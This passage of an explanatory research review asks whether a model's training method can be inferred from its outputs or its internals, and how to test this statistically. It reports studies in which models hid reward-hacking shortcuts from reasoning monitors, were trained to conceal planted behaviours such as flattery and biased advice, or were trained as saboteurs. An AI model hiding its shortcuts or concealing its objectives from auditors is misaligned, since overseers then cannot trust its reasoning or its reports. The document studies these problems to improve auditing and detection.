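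The study did not include a model trained by SFT on good answers to the same conversations. It therefore shows that reinforcement learning can improve honesty well beyond the training conversations, but not that imitation would have improved it less. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Flash suggest that imitation might also generalise, since SFT on chats instilled traits that appeared on unfamiliar inputs. A direct comparison would train the starting model by SFT on the trait-trained model's best answers, then test whether it matches that model on the 53 other tests and resists the bad characters equally well.

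Another comparison in the study shows more about what caused the improvement. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement over the standard model on any of ten tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The researchers used reinforcement learning on the same prompts for both models, so a tester who found one more honest than the other would have detected a difference in what the developers rewarded, not in the training method.

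The results come from single training runs. The trait-trained model also did better at programming and science, scoring 0.305 on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 0.234 for the standard model. It is hard to see why making 5% of the training data about honesty would improve programming, so ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the difference.

Honesty and accuracy were also hard to separate. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores for explaining one's own reasoning and uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.93 with an internal test of factual accuracy. Newer models may simply be better at both. Scores on most alignment tests were much less closely related, with an average correlation of about 0.1, so a good score on one does little to predict scores on the others.

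More cautious wording also does not prove better calibration. In one example, a user with itchy eyes every spring demands a definite diagnosis. The standard model's answer is hay fever, while the trait-trained model's answer is that hay fever is the most likely cause but not certain. The second answer is more careful, but to show that the trait-trained model is better calibrated, a tester would have to collect many such answers and count how often "most likely" turned out to be right.

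### Four ways to teach the same resistance

A study by Google researchers does include SFT and preference learning side by side. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wanted models to answer a question in the same way whether or not the prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. They compared four methods:

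- SFT on older answers, written by a different and usually weaker model.
- Output consistency training, in which the model first answers the question without the cue, then learns by SFT to give that same answer when the cue is present.
- DPO, with the model's answer to the plain question as the preferred answer and its answer to the question with the cue as the rejected one.
- Activation consistency training, which makes the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue resemble those on the plain prompt.

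Comparing output consistency training with DPO is especially useful because both take their good answers from the same source. The main difference is that DPO also trains against a bad answer. The table shows how often each model, when given multiple-choice MMLU questions, avoided picking a wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before | SFT, older answers | DPO | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
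|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

DPO was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini, which became clearly more sycophantic after training meant to reduce sycophancy. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so the preferred and rejected answers in many pairs were both correct and nearly alike. DPO would then have lowered the probability of good answers. In other experiments, pairs of very similar answers have caused DPO to fail.

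The Gemini row shows an unusually clear difference that an ordinary benchmark misses. On plain MMLU questions, the DPO model scored 89.6% and the output consistency model 89.1%, but their scores differed by 16 points when a user suggested a wrong answer. The training method probably caused this gap, because the two models had the same starting point and closely matched data, though the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. An evaluator still couldn't use the result to recognise DPO, because the difference was reversed on Gemma 2 2B.

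The source of the training answers mattered as much as the method. SFT on older answers and output consistency training are both SFT, but the first trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the second on its own fresh answers. Gemini's accuracy on plain MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on the GPT-3.5 Turbo answers, but barely changed after training on its own. If a tester had taken that drop as typical of SFT, the model trained on its own answers would have seemed to come from a different method.

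Irpan and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. For each of two models, the table gives the share of disguised harmful requests from the ClearHarm dataset that succeeded and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmful | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmless |
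|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 98.1% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| SFT, older answers | 3.9% | 81.9% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 20.8% | 91.4% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Output consistency | 33.7% | 92.4% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation consistency | 72.4% | 100.0% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

SFT on older answers had worked poorly against sycophancy, but it worked well here. It made Gemma safer than any other method did, and it left Gemini more willing to answer harmless requests than DPO did. The older answers came from the previous generation of Google's own models, not from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they were probably much better. Janiak and colleagues had found SFT far less safe than preference learning, but their SFT model had seen no safety data. When SFT includes good examples of refusal, most of that disadvantage seems to disappear.

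The harmless test contained only 105 requests, so the difference between DPO and output consistency training on Gemini could be due to chance. The researchers also picked one run per method from several learning rates, and some of the other runs were less safe but more helpful, so a model's position in the table depends partly on that choice.

### When the written reasoning is misleading

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester can read this reasoning for signs of whether a model is honest, and it typically reveals a good deal, but training can also change this text.

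Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. During that run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

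A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. If the shortcut still earns reward, the second option earns more. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop in the first run.

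A test that relies on the model's reasoning could report less cheating when the model is cheating more. As a rough illustration, suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase, and mentions 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. A tester who counts the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would report a fall of about 10%, and one who counts suspicious words would report a fall of 61%. Checking the solutions themselves would reveal the increase, and comparing them with the reasoning would also show that the model mentions a smaller share of its shortcuts.

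A KL penalty may also cause such a mismatch, even though it isn't aimed specifically at the reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks despite instructions not to. Only the model trained without a KL penalty wrote reasoning that matched what it did. A plausible reason is that the penalty discourages text the reference model would rarely write, including reasoning about cheating. Two runs are only weak evidence, but KL penalties are a standard part of RLHF.

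The problem also affects production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this has happened to the model they are testing. Reasoning that describes a shortcut is fairly strong evidence that the model considered one, but reasoning that mentions no shortcut is much weaker evidence that the model took none.

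## Blind identification of what a model was trained to do

Most of the experiments so far started from a known training method and measured its effects, but an outsider usually has a finished model and little information about how its developer trained it. In the best-known attempt to infer the method from a model's outputs, many researchers inferred the wrong one.

### The case of text-davinci-002

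Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) describes odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that could follow instructions, and compares it with the base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, that there is no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. If someone changed a few words partway through an answer from text-davinci-002, the model often returned to the same final sentence.

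Making the sampling more random did not restore the variety. A moderate increase in randomness changed little, and a larger one turned the text into nonsense before any sensible alternatives appeared.

The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", but OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, and the post now opens with a correction. The explanation had seemed reasonable because reinforcement learning favours whichever answer scores best, whereas a model trained to predict text should reproduce the variety of the text. OpenAI's documentation later described the method as SFT on examples written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the next model in the series, text-davinci-003.

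An SFT model's answers are as varied as its training examples, which may not vary much, and the argument for RLHF did not account for this. Suppose an earlier model answers a question bluntly 70% of the time and cautiously 30% of the time, and labellers give top marks to 5% of the blunt answers and 50% of the cautious ones. About 81% of the top-rated answers are then cautious, and a model that imitates them will be cautious 81% of the time. Repeating the process with the new model's answers raises the share to 98%.

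So the guess was wrong about the algorithm but partly right about the influence of human judgement. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* notes that text-davinci-002 learned from the same human feedback data as the RLHF models in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. An observer who sees only a model's outputs can easily confuse the use of RLHF with the influence of raters' preferences.

Low variety may even have been evidence against RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the loss of variety was greater in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models. RLHF can also narrow a model's outputs. *Mysteries of mode collapse* mentions a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text, and whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. If both RLHF and the method used to train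 text-davinci-002 can reduce variety, low variety is weak evidence for either.

The mistake also lasted because nobody could check it. At the time, OpenAI had published little more than a side note saying that its public models used a "similar but slightly different" method. The post's author discussed the effects of RLHF on this model with dozens of people over several months, and felt confirmed when people who might know better didn't object.

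### Planting behaviours and looking for them

A fair test of blind identification needs models whose training the researchers know but the investigators don't. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Four models share each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

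The researchers taught the behaviour in one of these ways:

- **Example transcripts.** The model learned by SFT from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 documents about tests of a fictional AI called PRISM-4, in which the behaviour appeared. Investigators then met the model under the name PRISM-4.

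The concealment training used an automated attacker that tried to make a model admit to the behaviour, and another model that rewrote the answers that gave it away. The SFT version trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The KTO version labelled the rewritten answers as desirable and the originals as undesirable.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, before this second step, models trained on transcripts disclosed their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so on about 51%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%, respectively. SFT also reduced disclosure, but for every behaviour the reduction was smaller than with KTO. The March figures seem to predate a correction to the KTO models, so the current rates may differ slightly.

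The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if an LLM judge found any of them correct. By default it could only chat with the model and set its instructions. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
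|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results of an automated audit with Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many answers with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded only 34.5–35.0% of the time with the same three techniques, no better than by chatting. One reason is that it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it.

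These techniques work because training also affects what a model writes outside its normal replies. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when it had the model write the user's messages, some of the imaginary users said they were from Anthropic. The investigator could then compare how the model treated different users. It identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one of these models and 15 of 16 on another.

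Tools that gave access to the model's activations helped less. On models that learned from documents and then underwent SFT to reduce disclosure, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding transcript models, and on models trained with KTO they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

### What the training changed

Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and SFT, and 22.2% on those trained with transcripts and KTO. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This is the most direct evidence that training can change what an audit finds, because the starting model, the 14 behaviours and the investigator were the same throughout. Every model also showed the behaviour it was trained to have more strongly than untrained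 Llama did, so the investigator always had something to find.

Comparing training on documents with training on transcripts does not test the kind of difference in training method that matters here, because the data differed but the model learned by imitation in both cases. The comparison between SFT and KTO is closer to one between imitation and preference learning. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that KTO conceals better because it uses the revealing answers as examples of what to avoid. However, the two versions also used somewhat different conversations, and the learning rate for SFT was twice as high. A classifier, not a human rater, decided which answers were undesirable.

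The effect also depends on the tool. With plain-text continuation, the investigator succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document models after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, so the concealment method hardly mattered. The tool's overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on transcript models. A likely reason is that the concealment training covered only chat replies and left much of what the model had learned from documents accessible in other formats.

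The investigator was asked to identify the trained behaviour, not whether a model had gone through SFT or KTO. An attempt to identify the training method could have been misleading because of an accidental pattern in the transcripts. The researchers checked 11,060 transcripts of investigations and found 2,240 in which a model continued past its own answer and wrote the user's next message. All but five of these came from KTO models, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have labelled those models KTO and almost never been wrong.

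But the habit of inventing user messages, which had looked like a near-perfect sign of the training method, came from a mistake in the data rather than the method itself. In about 11% of the KTO training pairs, the desirable text was a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

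### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning on a single behaviour tends to leave a concentrated trace, whereas a behaviour that emerges from millions of varied examples may be weaker and more diffuse. The investigator also knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

In other respects, planted quirks may be harder to find than natural ones. Developers don't normally train a model to deny its habits, and a natural tendency to flatter would show up in ordinary conversations. Llama also had quirks before the experiment, so the investigator could find a real problem and still fail because it was not the planted one.

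Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates also don't show how often an investigator would report a problem in a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This task was much easier than AuditBench's because the developers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. Two benign models are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

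Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an earlier exercise more closely related to preference learning. Researchers taught a model about errors in the reward models used for RLHF and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited others that the training had not rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. This shows that investigators can sometimes work out what training has taught a model to pursue, but not that they could tell whether it learned the objective by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

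### Recognising the same model

Statistical tests can much more reliably answer the narrower question of whether two services are running the same model. A customer might use such a test to check that a provider is serving the open model it advertises.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, to test whether both sets could plausibly come from one distribution. Counting how often each answer occurs would not work, because almost every long answer in a sample is unique. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible answers of 50 tokens.

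The tests instead measure how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples are about as similar as answers from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. In the earlier example, one model flatters 30% of the time and another 76%. If two answers count as similar only when both flatter or neither does, the average similarity is 0.58 within the first model, 0.64 within the second and 0.40 between them, so the result is about 0.42. The test easily separates these two models even though their diversity is almost the same.

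*DiFR* (2025) describes another test. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and about 100 from a reference model that the tester runs. The tester scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens, and finds the position of the service's answer among the others. If the two models are the same, every position is equally likely. If the positions cluster at one end over many prompts, the models differ. The tester needs token probabilities from the reference model but only text from the service.

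Neither test reveals a model's training method. A difference from the reference model could come from another round of preference learning, a changed system prompt, or compression to save memory. If there is no difference, the tester can infer the training method only when they already know how the reference model was trained. Even then the inference could be wrong, because a close enough copy made by SFT would also pass.

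### Recognising a teacher

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. The student is rarely a perfect copy, so a sensitive test of whether two models behave identically would distinguish most students from their teachers. To detect distillation, a tester needs to check whether the suspected student resembles one teacher more than it resembles other possible teachers, and whether it resembles that teacher more than comparable, unrelated models do.

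Some of the experiments discussed earlier suggest that blind identification can work. The LLaMA models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT used lists about as often as ChatGPT did, and Google DeepMind's student models picked up Gemini's confusion about dates when trained on Gemini's answers, but not when trained on other teachers' answers. Shared habits are stronger evidence if they are unusual, as the date confusion was. Many assistants use lists often, and developers often mix answers from several teachers, so an ordinary stylistic habit may not identify a particular teacher.

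The LLaMA copies also show why recognising a model's lineage is different from recognising its training method. A tester who noticed ChatGPT's style in a copy could correctly infer that ChatGPT's answers had influenced it. But the tester would be wrong to conclude that the copy had been through RLHF, as ChatGPT had, because the researchers trained the copies only by imitation.

### Recognising the training data

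Showing that a model had learned from a particular set of example answers would be evidence of SFT. Zhang and colleagues tested how well existing methods detect individual training examples. They compared 250 examples used in training with 250 similar held-out ones for each of four kinds of task and each stage of training. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random unused one, so guessing gives 0.5.

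The best of twelve methods, Min-K%++, uses the least probable tokens in a text, on the assumption that a model gives fewer tokens a very low probability in text it has seen. Its average score was only 0.529. The table gives its results by stage.

| Stage | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions | Question answering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.510 | 0.610 | 0.583 | 0.618 | 0.580 |
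| DPO | 0.504 | 0.543 | 0.473 | 0.544 | 0.516 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.529 | 0.437 | 0.528 | 0.470 | 0.491 |

SFT data left the clearest trace. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because SFT directly raises the probability of the example answers, while DPO changes the probability of one answer relative to another and reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. The dataset sizes make this explanation more plausible, because larger datasets are generally harder to detect and the SFT set was about eight times the size of the DPO set.

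A score of 0.618 is almost useless for deciding whether a model trained on one particular example, but it is more informative about a whole set. With 250 examples in each group, chance would typically move the score by only about 0.026 from 0.5. A tester with a suspected SFT dataset might therefore be able to show that a developer had used it. The tester would also need similar examples that the developer had definitely not used, and the model's probabilities for the tokens in a supplied text, which chat services don't normally reveal.

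The need to compare similar examples is a serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues tested a detection method on question-and-answer text and programming tasks, neither of which the model had trained on. The method still reached an AUC of 0.908 because the two kinds of text differ. Results from a study of training methods could likewise reflect differences in data if all its SFT models had trained on one dataset and all its preference-trained models on another.

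Small experiments can also overstate how well a method works. A simpler version of the method had an average AUC of 0.80 with 10,000 training examples, but 0.50 with 100,000. Comparing the model's probabilities with those of its base model raised the AUC at 100,000 examples to 0.73, but such comparisons were no longer effective at the full scale of more than two million examples.

### What internal access adds

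A tester who can compare a model's activations with those of the model it was fine-tuned from can sometimes learn much more. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice.

One study fed 10,000 random texts from the web to each fine-tuned model and to its original version, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens. It then translated this difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model wrote. The results often reflected the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model that had learned a fondness for cats from number sequences alone, the difference translated into the words "cat", "kitty" and "tiger".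 With the difference added to its activations, the same model brought cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from these results. The table shows how often it identified the general purpose, and how often it also got most of the details right.

| Information available to the agent | General purpose | Most details |
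|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is a much larger benefit than AuditBench's investigator got from internal access. One likely reason is that AuditBench's tools did not subtract the original model's activations from the trained model's. Another is that Minder and colleagues' agent had no tool for trying a hundred prompts at once, so internal access was compared with a weaker alternative.

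The training data may matter even more. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. Half of the conversations used to train AuditBench's transcript models were also ordinary, which may have hidden the trace in a similar way. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no readable trace. The method therefore works best on models trained for one narrow purpose, which most commercial assistants are not. Even then, it reveals the subject of the training data but not whether the model learned from them by imitation or from preferences.

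In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for internal differences between training methods. They applied six algorithms (PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO) to three small models, using versions of the same preference dataset. All the algorithms except ORPO led to similar scores on MT-Bench.

| Starting model | Before | After the other five algorithms | After ORPO |
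|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.59–4.94 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.23–6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.28–7.39 | 5.41 |

The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's activations which of two answers the dataset marked as better. KTO and GRPO raised the probe's accuracy above its level on the starting model, while PPO and SimPO changed it little. On Llama and Qwen, DPO and ORPO lowered it. DPO and KTO gave Qwen almost the same score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, even though DPO lowered the probe's accuracy and KTO raised it. Internal measurements can therefore distinguish models that score almost the same on a chat benchmark.

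The reason for the pattern is less clear. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to DPO and ORPO training directly on the relative probabilities of two answers, but SimPO does the same and did not have this effect. The algorithms also used different versions of the data, which may explain some of the differences.

The researchers also did not try to identify an algorithm blindly. They did not include a model given only more SFT, and all three starting models had already been through post-training, so the results concern the last step of a longer process. The internal signs also varied between model families. In Llama and Qwen, ORPO strongly suppressed a feature that was very active in the starting model, but in SmolLM3 the corresponding feature stayed about as active as before, so a tester who had learned to recognise ORPO from the first two families would have missed it in the third.

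## Designing a test that could show a difference

None of the comparisons so far varied only the training method. In some, the data or the learning rate also differed, and many relied on a single training run. A better experiment could test, for example, whether DPO makes a model give in to mistaken users more often than SFT does.

### Four versions of one model

The experiment starts from one base model, which avoids the differences between base models that made ChatGPT and its LLaMA copies so hard to compare. The researchers give it a short SFT stage on human-written answers, so that it can hold a conversation without copying a preference-trained model. They save this checkpoint and have it write two answers to each of, say, 50,000 new prompts. People then pick the better answer in each pair. Because the checkpoint writes all the answers in these pairs, neither method uses training data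 from a stronger model.

The researchers then train four versions of the checkpoint on the same prompts:

| Method | Real preferences | Shuffled preferences |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitate the preferred answer | Imitate either answer at random |
| DPO | Learn from the pair as labelled | Learn from the pair with labels assigned at random |

Training on shuffled preferences serves as a placebo, showing what the extra training does when the labels carry no information. Suppose the SFT model gives in to 22% of mistaken users when trained on real preferences and 14% when trained on shuffled ones, while the DPO model gives in to 31% and 21%. With real preferences, the DPO model's rate is nine percentage points higher. Only two of those points come from the raters' choices, which added ten points under DPO and eight under SFT. The other seven come from something DPO does even when the labels are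 meaningless. Comparing only the models trained on real preferences would show the nine-point total but not this split.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used this kind of sham for DPO. The real preference data were 1,000 pairs based on trivia questions. In half, the user suggested a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrected it. In the other half, the user was right and the preferred reply agreed, so that the model would not simply learn to contradict people. Training on these pairs cut the sycophancy rate from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a small Gemma model. The sham used the same prompts, with the preferred and rejected replies swapped at random.

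A sham of this kind is a weaker control than it looks. Let m be the amount by which DPO has raised one answer relative to the other, compared with the reference model. If each answer is equally likely to carry the "preferred" label, the average loss is

− ½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

which is lowest at m = 0. Unless the model memorises individual pairs, sham training therefore tends to leave it where it started. Pandey was mainly interested in whether DPO changed an internal signal for false statements, and the sham changed the measure of that signal by no more than 0.002. This could mean that DPO training is harmless in itself, or only that the sham model hardly moved. Since Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far a model moves, a fifth version would be useful, trained on a real but irrelevant preference, such as one for British spelling. The researchers should also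 report each version's KL distance from the starting checkpoint.

### Equal chat scores and tests fixed in advance

Each version needs several training runs with different seeds, because the same procedure can produce models that behave differently outside the training distribution. The researchers should also try the same number of learning rates for each method and choose among them by chat score, not by final test results. Otherwise the comparison may only show that they tuned one method better.

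To match the models, the researchers save checkpoints throughout each run and keep the one closest to a target, such as winning 40% of comparisons on a chat benchmark. A difference in behaviour then can't be explained by one model being better or more effectively trained. The researchers should pick the checkpoints using half of the benchmark's prompts and check that the models still match on the other half, because a checkpoint picked for a score near 40% may have reached that score partly by luck.

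Matching models on benchmark scores can also hide an effect. If the benchmark's judge gives agreeable answers higher scores, two models may score equally partly because they flatter equally. Comparing the models again after equal amounts of training would show whether the result depends on the matching.

The researchers then choose the out-of-distribution tests before they train any models. These might include medical questions, questions in another language and users who object for several turns. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% significance level, and researchers may be tempted to base a paper on that result.

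*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is a good example of fixing tests in advance. It covers open models at several stages of training. Before querying any of them, Naboulsi fixed a set of 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and registered the hypotheses, the statistical formulas and a title for each experiment in case it found nothing. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and it was not. Without the registration, it would have been easy to present the overall rise as support for the theory.

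### How many answers are enough

Naboulsi's first analysis had 73% power, so it had a 27% chance of missing an effect of the expected size. Adding three checkpoints raised the power to 83%, and the predicted pattern still did not appear, which makes the negative result more convincing.

For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed from each model for 80% power at the 5% level is about

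n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one model gives in 2% of the time and the other 4%, the test needs about 1,140 answers from each model (7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004). With 20 tests, the significance threshold tightens to 0.25% and the number rises to about 2,170.

Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out. If a model fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing 1,000 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to about 5% when p reaches 0.3%. A perfect score on 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

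A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models behave alike, though researchers often take it as evidence that they do. Suppose each model answers 200 questions, and the first fails 4 times and the second 8. The difference in failure rates is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to +5.3 percentage points, so the second model could be failing several times as often as the first.

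An equivalence test requires evidence that the models are similar, rather than evidence that they differ. The researchers first state a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, such as one percentage point. They conclude that the models are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and +1 points. (This is the same as two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.) If both models fail 2% of the time, 500 answers from each would give an interval of about ±1.5 points, which is too wide to fit within the margin. An 80% chance of showing equivalence would take about 3,360 answers from each. The matched models' chat scores should also pass an equivalence test, with a margin suited to the benchmark.

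Pandey measured the internal signal by the AUC of a classifier that separates false statements from true ones, and set a margin in advance of 0.05 in either direction for changes in that AUC. Real DPO changed the AUC by 0.008 in Mistral and 0.026 in Gemma, and the confidence intervals before and after training overlapped. However, this overlap doesn't establish equivalence, since very noisy measurements would also produce it. To establish equivalence, the confidence interval for the change itself has to fit inside the margin. For Gemma, that interval could extend only 0.024 beyond the estimate, which is hard to achieve with 200 statements.

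### Prompts and training runs as units

The figure of 1,140 assumes independent answers. A researcher could collect that many by asking 57 questions 20 times each, but the answers to one question tend to be alike. If the correlation between answers to the same question is ρ, then N answers with m per question carry about as much information as

N / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,140 answers are worth about 109. Asking 1,140 different questions once each would be much better for learning how the model treats questions in general. Repeated sampling is still useful for finding out how it treats a particular question. All the models should get the same questions, so that the researchers can compare them question by question and some of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

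The number of training runs also limits what a test can detect. Suppose runs of the same method differ in how often the model gives in, with a standard deviation of three points. With one run per method, chance would produce differences between methods with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, however many questions the researchers ask. To detect a true difference of five points with 80% power, they would need about seven runs of each method. Three runs of each would be too few for a simple rank test, even if every DPO run scored higher than every SFT run, because a perfect split in either direction would occur by chance 10% of the time. With four runs of each, it would occur about 3% of the time. Pandey used a single seed, although each training run took an hour or less on one graphics processor.

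A claim about methods in general would also need several base models. Naboulsi found that asking for citations increased fabrication in post-trained models by 47.8 points relative to base models (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁴). The p-value is that small because the data include thousands of answers, but those answers came from only twelve checkpoints, three of them base models. A test that treated each checkpoint as one unit and shuffled the labels could not give a p-value below about 0.005, because there are only 220 ways to choose three checkpoints out of twelve. The effect was still 41.5 points after three more checkpoints were added. But the three original base models had invented fewer citations when asked for them, and the new base model invented more, so a conclusion about base models drawn from the first three would have been wrong.

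### Where to look for differences

Ordinary chat prompts mostly reveal differences in style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model described how the two answers to each prompt differed, and a program grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses, which a judge checked on 500 new prompts. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found an undocumented rise in the share of answers that used tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%.

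The method also detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave dangerous advice, although this showed in only 3.4% of the comparisons. But it failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts.

Putting models under pressure over several turns can bring out differences. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. In one scenario, the model criticises a business plan, and the user then claims to have experience with start-ups. To pass, the model must maintain its criticism unless the user gives a better argument. A judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

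Some behaviours separated the models much better than others. Average scores for protecting privacy ranged from 1.22 to 5.00, and those for sycophancy from 2.81 to 4.95. Nearly all the models did well at refusing harmful content, with an overall average of 4.65, and in 27 scenarios every model got the same score. Running such scenarios takes resources but doesn't help tell the models apart.

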